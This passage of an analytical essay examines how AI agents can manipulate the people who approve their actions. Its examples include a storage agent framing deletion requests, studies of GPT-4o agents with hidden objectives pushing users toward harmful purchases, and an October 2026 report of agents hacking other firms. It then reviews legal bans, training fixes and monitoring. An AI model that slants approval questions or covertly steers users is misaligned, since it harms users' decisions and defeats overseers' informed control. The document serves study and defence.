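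The table shows the share of people whose belief changed in the direction the model or the cards favoured. "Strengthened" means someone who already leaned that way (or was neutral) moved much further, and "flipped" means someone switched from the opposite side.

| Topic and change in belief | Goal and manipulative tactics | Goal only | Slanted cards | Significant difference between the two AI groups? |
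|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |

On policy, the model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses and got about the same result. The tactics may still have had an effect, because the gap in flipped beliefs was about 4 points with a margin of error of about 6, so the true advantage could be nearly 10 points or nothing. In finance the tactics helped to strengthen beliefs but not to flip them, and in health they helped with both. They made no significant difference to what people did in any of the three domains.

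Some tactics may even backfire. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to adopt the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting.

The aim to influence also failed on health topics, where the model that had only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%). The researchers suggest that its safety training on health topics made it less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. On Noggle's early account, the model could still have acted manipulatively in conversations that did not change people's beliefs.

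Both versions of the model in this study had a persuasive goal, and the cards were also selected to persuade. The experiment compares tactics, so it cannot show what difference an aim to influence makes.

In a smaller part of the same study, which comes closer to testing this, the researchers had the model talk to simulated participants about policy. When they told it only to help the participant reach a decision, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. The covert goal alone therefore greatly changed what the model wrote. Since the participants were simulated, we don't know how much it would have changed real people's decisions.

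### A neutral agent compared with hidden objectives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with different aims in conversations with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

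The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help and do what was best for the user. A second agent had a hidden objective. It would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
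|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

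In this experiment, the agent's aim predicted the effect very well. A hidden objective more than doubled the rate of harmful switches for purchases and more than tripled it for emotional problems. The supplied strategies did not increase either rate, which fits the policy results from Google DeepMind and shows that an agent with a goal can find persuasive things to say without a list of tactics.

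The neutral agent had an aim too, though, which was to benefit the user, and it probably steered some people towards the good option. The agents with hidden objectives were also instructed to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider the vulnerabilities that went with the user's personality. Some of the difference may come from those instructions.

The neutral agent's results matter for an effect-based account because more than a quarter of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option after people talked to it, even though it had no aim to cause this. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the model may have swayed people. But everyone in the trial talked to an agent, so we can't tell how many would have switched after thinking for longer on their own. Under Tarsney's definition, we need that comparison before we can attribute any of these switches to the agent.

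Few people seem to have noticed the influence. Of the 154 participants who talked to an agent with a hidden objective, 23 (15%) mentioned signs of it in their comments. The true figure may be higher, because nobody asked them directly whether the agent had an ulterior motive. For purchases, more people mentioned influence when the agent had a list of strategies. But each group had only 38 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

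Most participants also described the manipulative agents as helpful. In the Google DeepMind study, people who discussed policy with the model that had only a covert goal rated its balance 3.7 out of 5 on average. These ratings are a reason for caution about *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), where respondents rated an AI interviewer as impartial. The interviewer may well have been impartial, but people also give good ratings to agents that are not.

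### Questions and arguments

The agents in both trials were advocates, with five to ten or more turns to make a case, answer objections and bring in new facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites an earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to make it persuasive than personalisation or model size. An agent that asks for permission in one line, and changes only the framing, has far fewer means of persuasion, so we can't assume that a hidden aim would raise approvals by 30 points, as it did harmful choices.

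Some persuasion studies count questions as a way of persuading. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model, and the researchers examined what it had said to those who changed their opinion. The success rate was 45% for probing questions (such as asking for the person's thoughts), 50% for logical arguments, and 83% for encouraging people to consider real organisations or sources. These figures can't show which approach works best, because the model's choice of approach may have depended on how the debate was going.

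In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), about 68% of a persuasive chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it could adapt to people's physiological signals, compared with 92% when it couldn't. People rated the adaptive version as more persuasive, but the researchers leave open whether asking fewer questions contributed. Many of the questions were rhetorical, such as one suggesting that using AI at any stage of writing gradually weakens writers. Such a question makes an argument and nothing happens if the person doesn't answer it, unlike an approval prompt, where the overseer's answer decides whether the archives survive.

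*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes conversations in which language models tried to persuade people and control conversations in which they did not. People's beliefs changed more when the models were trying to persuade them. But the control conversations were about different topics, so either the topic or the aim could explain the difference.

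### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives the same decision to agents that differ only in whether they aim for a particular answer, has each agent write one short question, and measures what people decide. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could give three copies of one model the same facts about the archives and tell one to get a yes, one to get a no, and one to get a decision either way. Each copy would write a question, and overseers would answer without knowing which copy had written it. Another group would receive A or B at random, and a final group would get a full briefing, so that researchers could tell which approvals people would stand by.

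They would have to check that the questions contained the same facts, since an agent aiming for a yes might leave some out. Existing tests for leading questions would not be enough. *SparkMe* (2026), which evaluates AI interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, an assumption or a judgment of the person's answer. That rule suits interviewers, who are trying to learn what someone thinks, but a request for permission has to tell the overseer something new, so both A and B would count as leading.

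An aim can affect the answers only by changing what the agent writes, when it asks, or whom it asks. The experiment would therefore measure how much an aim changes the agent's wording and how much that change affects decisions.

Suppose the agent that wants a yes uses wording A 90% of the time, and the agent that wants only a decision uses it 50% of the time. With the invented approval figures for the archives (70 out of 100 for A and 50 for B), the first agent would get 68 approvals per 100 and the second would get 60. Using A instead of B adds 20 approvals per 100, but the difference in aim adds only 8. For an 80% chance of detecting these differences, researchers would need about 90 overseers per group to compare the wordings and about 560 per group to compare the agents. A small study could easily detect the effect of the wording and miss the effect of the aim.

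Now suppose the agent that aims only to get a decision has learned to write A from old maintenance requests, and also uses it 90% of the time. Both agents would get 68 approvals, so removing the aim of getting a yes would not protect anyone, and the developer should rewrite the question. If the agent that aims only to get a decision used B instead, changing the other agent's aim would help too, and would probably also improve questions the developer had not thought to check.

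## What laws, company rules and agent designs require

A developer who wants fewer ill-informed approvals can change what the agent is trying to get or change the question it sends. Similarly, some laws, company rules and safety designs address the aim of a question, some address its effect, and a few address both.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans selling or using some manipulative AI systems. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behavior. The ban applies only if the techniques also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause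 significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" was added during drafting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered subliminal techniques intended to modify behaviour. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to cases where nobody intended the change in behaviour.

"Purposefully" suggests that manipulation depends on intent, while "effect" suggests that it depends on results. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reconcile the two by treating the kind of technique and its result as separate conditions. A technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. No human needs to have intended this. A system may have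 learned to manipulate from the many examples in its training data, a possibility for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or because manipulation led to better ratings. For the condition about results, a company's intent to distort behaviour is "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition".

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count as purposeful, as long as the provider took appropriate precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely.

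Read this way, the first condition resembles Klenk's functional account with a duty of care added. An agent that learned wording A ("97% of these archives will never be needed") because training rewarded approvals would probably meet it. An agent that chooses at random between A and B ("3% of these archives will be needed") would probably fall under the exception if its developers had been careful. The two accounts differ on an agent that imitates old maintenance requests. Klenk would count it as manipulative only if people had kept the habit because it worked, while the guidelines expressly cover techniques a system learned from its data.

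Wording A might also count as a subliminal technique, a category that does not require purpose. The European Commission includes "misdirection" in this category, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people fail to notice other content, often by exploiting cognitive biases. A arguably does this to the 3%. The fact that A is true would not help the company, because the guidelines take inspiration from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

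It is less clear whether A impairs judgment "appreciably". The test in consumer law is how a practice would affect an average person, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. But the test is not statistical, so showing that A gets 20 more approvals per 100 overseers than B would be useful evidence but would not settle the matter.

### The harm threshold

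Most slanted questions would fall outside the ban because they do too little harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. Irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, and the examples include the destruction of property.

Suppose one batch of archives contains duplicate marketing photographs and another contains the only copies of former employees' pension records. The agent asks A about both, and 70 of 100 overseers approve each time. Losing the photographs would do little harm, but losing the pension records could permanently cost people money. The ban could therefore apply only to the question about the pension records, even though the agent influenced the overseers in the same way both times. Tarsney's and Klenk's definitions don't require harm, so they would treat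 the two questions alike.

A high threshold makes sense for a ban with heavy penalties. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the guidelines call for a narrow interpretation. The threshold also lets a company comply with Article 5 and still send overseers badly slanted questions.

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) think the ban overlooks gradual influence. Their paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on a draft that already contained the words "purposefully manipulative". They proposed identifying such techniques by the system's incentive, its intent and the covertness of its influence, which is a stricter test than the one the guidelines later adopted. But they wanted the law to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system could change what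 someone likes now and affect what they do much later. An asking agent could similarly get overseers used to approving small requests, so that they later approve a large one without reading it.

Krook (2025) makes a related criticism in *Manipulation and the AI Act* about chatbots that people use for therapy. Krook grants that the Act covers harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent those caused by months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Telling users that they are talking to an AI system may not help either, since some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust. Likewise, a label reading "AI-generated request" would not correct the emphasis on 97% for an overseer.

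### Where the ban stood in late 2026

The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The guidelines appeared the same month but are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), so courts could read "purposefully" more strictly. Penalties for prohibited practices came into force on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The rules on enforcing the ban were due to follow a year later.

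A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The package left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

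A prominent test of the Act concerns hacking rather than manipulation. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies even to these hacks.

### Intent in financial and consumer law

Financial regulators generally describe market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply and demand, and therefore of price. According to Carroll and colleagues, US law requires the manipulation to be intentional, while UK law does not.

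Suppose a trading program has learned to place large orders and cancel them seconds later, because this moves the price in its favour. Nobody designed it to do so. If the rule doesn't require intent, a regulator could concentrate on the false impression the orders gave. Otherwise the regulator would also have to find an intention in the program or in the people behind it, and it is difficult to attribute aims to trained systems. But dropping the intent requirement also causes problems, especially in criminal law, where punishment usually depends on what the accused knew or meant to do.

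Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that most US laws against deceptive trading do not require intent, but that courts still treat proof of it as key evidence. This is a problem for cases about algorithms, since there is little precedent on what an algorithm intends. Willis also points out that a company may show so many personalised advertisements that it cannot monitor them all or recover what a particular customer saw. The same could happen with an agent that writes a new approval prompt each time. Whether the law judges manipulation by aim or by effect, an investigator needs a record of the question the overseer read.

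### Company rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. The word "attempt" makes this definition depend on intent. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, which resembles Breakey's sunlight test. An agent would have something awkward to disclose if it chose A for its approvals, but not if it copied the figure from its software.

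The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. They count selective emphasis as one way of steering, and A fairly fits that description. But the rule depends on whose agenda the emphasis serves. If a vendor wants quick clean-ups and instructs its agent accordingly, the agent is arguably pursuing the vendor's agenda, not its own.

Rules like these work best for a model that can recognise what it is trying to do. They help less with an agent that sends A by reflex because training rewarded approvals. Such an agent could do its best to follow a rule against trying to manipulate people and still send A. A rule about the question itself, such as "state both percentages", would be easier for the agent to follow and for a developer to check.

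### Training that ignores influence on the answer

Developers can also try to remove the agent's incentive to slant its questions. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to limit what the agent can do to people or penalise it for influencing them. The second is to hide the incentive by training the agent as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state.

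Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop the second approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer first identifies the *delicate state*, the things the agent should not use as a means to reward, such as a person's beliefs or moods. The designer then specifies the state's *natural distribution*, which describes how it would develop without the agent's influence. In training, the agent receives the reward it would have earned if the delicate state had followed that distribution. The objective is *path-specific* because it counts only the agent's effects on the reward that do not pass through the delicate state.

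For the storage agent, the relevant path runs from the wording through the answer to the reward. Suppose the designer treats the overseer's answer as delicate and sets its natural distribution at 60% approval. If an approval is worth one point, the training reward for either wording is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Under ordinary training, A would earn 0.7 and B would earn 0.5. The path-specific objective removes this difference, so training no longer rewards the agent for influencing the overseer's answer, and the agent loses its control incentive. Only the training calculation changes, and the agent must still wait for the overseer's real answer and obey it.

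The new objective removes a reason to slant the question but doesn't give the agent a reason to be fair. Suppose the agent had already learned from old maintenance requests to use wording A 97% of the time. Because the objective treats both wordings alike, the habit would persist, and the agent would get about 69 approvals per 100 overseers. This would not be manipulation on an intent-based account, and usually not on Klenk's functional account either. By Tarsney's standard, the questions would be as manipulative as before.

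The design also removes an incentive to explain risks clearly. A clear explanation changes the overseer's answer too, so training would no longer reward it if it helped only through that answer. A designer could try to block the path through attention and leave the path through understanding open. But that requires a causal model that separates the two, and Carroll and colleagues think it is hard to decide which aspects of a person we are comfortable letting a system influence.

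### Learning processes the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and colleagues approach the problem through what the agent learns from people. To rule out cases like that of the child who picks a career by picking which parent to ask, they define two properties of a learning process. Let *ρ*(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the process assigns to goal *R* after the agent has seen the history *h*. The process is *unriggable* if, for each goal, the average

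Σ P(*h* | *π*) · *ρ*(*R* | *h*), summed over histories *h*,

is the same for every policy *π* the agent could follow. The agent may learn a good deal about its goal, but it cannot shift what it should expect to learn.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on which environment *μ* the agent is in, and the history merely provides evidence about that environment:

*ρ*(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*), summed over environments *μ*.

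Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

Suppose the storage agent's goal becomes "delete" after a yes and "keep" after a no. If the agent chooses the wording, it can set the probability of "delete" at 0.7 by asking A or at 0.5 by asking B, so it can rig the process. Now suppose the designer takes away this choice and has a fair coin select the wording. The probability becomes

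0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6,

whatever the agent wants. If the agent also has no say over when it asks or whom, the process is unriggable. It is even uninfluenceable, because the agent can alter neither the coin nor the overseer.

The framing effect remains, because the answers of 20 in every 100 overseers still depend on the coin. If the 40 overseers who would endorse the deletion after a full briefing approve it under both wordings, the coin leads to an average of 20 mistaken approvals per 100, compared with 30 under A and 10 under B. Always using B would also make the process unriggable, with half as many mistakes as the coin. The definitions limit how the agent can influence the answer, but the designer still has to choose a good question.

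A better design would treat the answer as evidence of what the overseer would endorse in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, with full information and time to think. On the same assumption, a yes to A comes from someone who would endorse the deletion 40 times out of 70, or 57% of the time. For B it is 40 times out of 50, or 80%. Someone who refuses would never endorse it. Before asking, the agent therefore expects a 40% chance of endorsement with either wording:

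- A: 0.7 × 57% = 40%
- B: 0.5 × 80% = 40%

The agent can't move this average, but it can choose the more informative question. Suppose a deletion is worth +1 if the overseer would endorse it and −1 otherwise. Deleting after each yes would be worth 0.10 per question with A and 0.30 with B, so the agent would choose B even without a rule against slanting.

The weakness is that the agent needs the right figures. Suppose its designer assumed that a yes is 80% reliable whatever the wording. The agent would then expect a 56% chance of endorsement if it asked A and 40% if it asked B. A would appear to be worth 0.42 per question and B 0.30, so the agent would again expect to do better by slanting the question. To get correct figures, the designer has to brief real overseers, at least for a sample of questions.

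### What better questions cost the overseer

Measures aimed at the effect change what the overseer reads, and they use up attention. In 2026, Wang and colleagues modeled several agents that share one busy person. They counted the interruption when a question arrives and the time spent answering it as separate demands on that person's attention.

Suppose an interruption takes 60 seconds from an overseer's work, and reading and answering A or B takes another 10. A question that gives both figures ("97% of these archives will never be needed and 3% will") takes one second longer to read and, as before, gets 45 approvals. The table compares the options, again assuming that everyone who approves under B also approves under A, and that the 40 overseers who would endorse the deletion approve every version. All the numbers are invented.

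| What the overseer gets | Seconds per overseer | Mistaken approvals per 100 overseers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 10 |
| Both figures in one question | 71 | 5 |
| A and B at separate times, with two approvals required | 140 | 10 |
| A two-hour briefing | 7,260 | 0 |

Stating both figures is the best trade-off here because it makes answering take slightly longer but doesn't add an interruption. Asking twice doubles both the answering time and the interruptions. In this example, it also does no better than asking B once, because it still misses the 10 overseers who approve both versions but would refuse after a briefing. For someone who receives 200 requests a day, the extra second would add just over three minutes a day, and the second question would add nearly four hours.

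Asking both versions together would save an interruption, but overseers would probably notice the repetition and try to be consistent. Asking both would then be a clumsy way of showing both figures. Showing both figures is also imperfect, because it may shift people's choices slightly, as it did in Gaines's experiment.

Two wordings of a question are more useful for testing it than for making each decision. A developer could randomly give some overseers wording A and others wording B, then compare the approval rates. The overseers would have received a request anyway, so the test takes almost no extra attention, and the developer can use the result for every later request of the same kind. The test can show only whether the wording matters, not which approvals overseers would stand by, so the developer would still need to brief a few of them.

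An agent can also avoid a framing effect by not asking. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent can search existing records for the missing information and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

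*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

Suppose there is an even chance that a company policy says how long to keep the archives, and each search has an even chance of finding the policy if it exists. The first search succeeds 25% of the time. If it fails, the second succeeds 17% of the time, and if that fails too, the third succeeds 10% of the time. At some point another search is no longer worth the effort, and the agent should ask.

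If the agent has other work to do, asking earlier may be better, because the agent can carry on while the person answers. Wang and colleagues also show that no ranking that scores each task separately always puts waiting questions in the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. On their artificial test cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

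The model accounts for delay, searching, interruptions and answering time, but not mistaken answers, because it assumes every answer is correct. A company that used it to schedule approval prompts would therefore count the extra second a fairer question takes but not the mistakes it prevents. Adding a penalty for each mistaken approval would correct this.

### Defensive systems and records

Tarsney's defensive systems, which add context to misleading AI output, would also take up the overseer's attention to reduce the effect. Tarsney thinks language models are already fairly well suited to this work. He cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which models could criticise summaries of longer texts and find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. A defensive system would have to be accurate itself, so developers would first need to solve hallucination.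 Tarsney expects that to be easier than preventing manipulation, because hallucination should decrease as models improve, whereas manipulation may become more serious.

Defensive systems could also assess a model's behaviour as a whole. One overseer sees a single question and cannot tell whether the agent habitually picks the reassuring figure. A system that reads thousands of its questions can. To make this possible, Tarsney proposes what he calls extreme transparency, under which AI-generated content would carry three records:

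- the exact version of the model that produced it
- the prompt that the model received
- the full output before anyone edited it

He has public content such as advertising and political messages in mind, but the records would suit approval prompts too. A company can keep them for its own agents more easily than a regulator can for the whole internet. They would also help someone who judges manipulation by its aim. If the agent's instructions told it to maximise approvals, that would be good evidence of what its wording was for. If the instructions were neutral, an investigator would have to look at the agent's training.

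Whoever runs a defensive system gains influence over the people who read its notes. Tarsney considers requiring these systems by law, with regulators maintaining them and perhaps taxing AI operators to pay for them. He would support this only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral. Alternatives include industry standards and browser plug-ins from non-profit organisations. A company faces an equivalent risk if the vendor that sells the storage agent also supplies the system that comments on it, because the vendor profits when overseers approve.

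The notes also take time to read. If each takes 10 seconds, an overseer who gets 200 requests a day would spend about 33 minutes reading notes if every request had one, and about 7 minutes if only the most misleading fifth did. But overseers might then assume that a request without a note had been checked, and read it less carefully. A developer who adds notes to only some requests would have to find out how many slanted questions the system misses, and whether overseers approve more of those than they did before.
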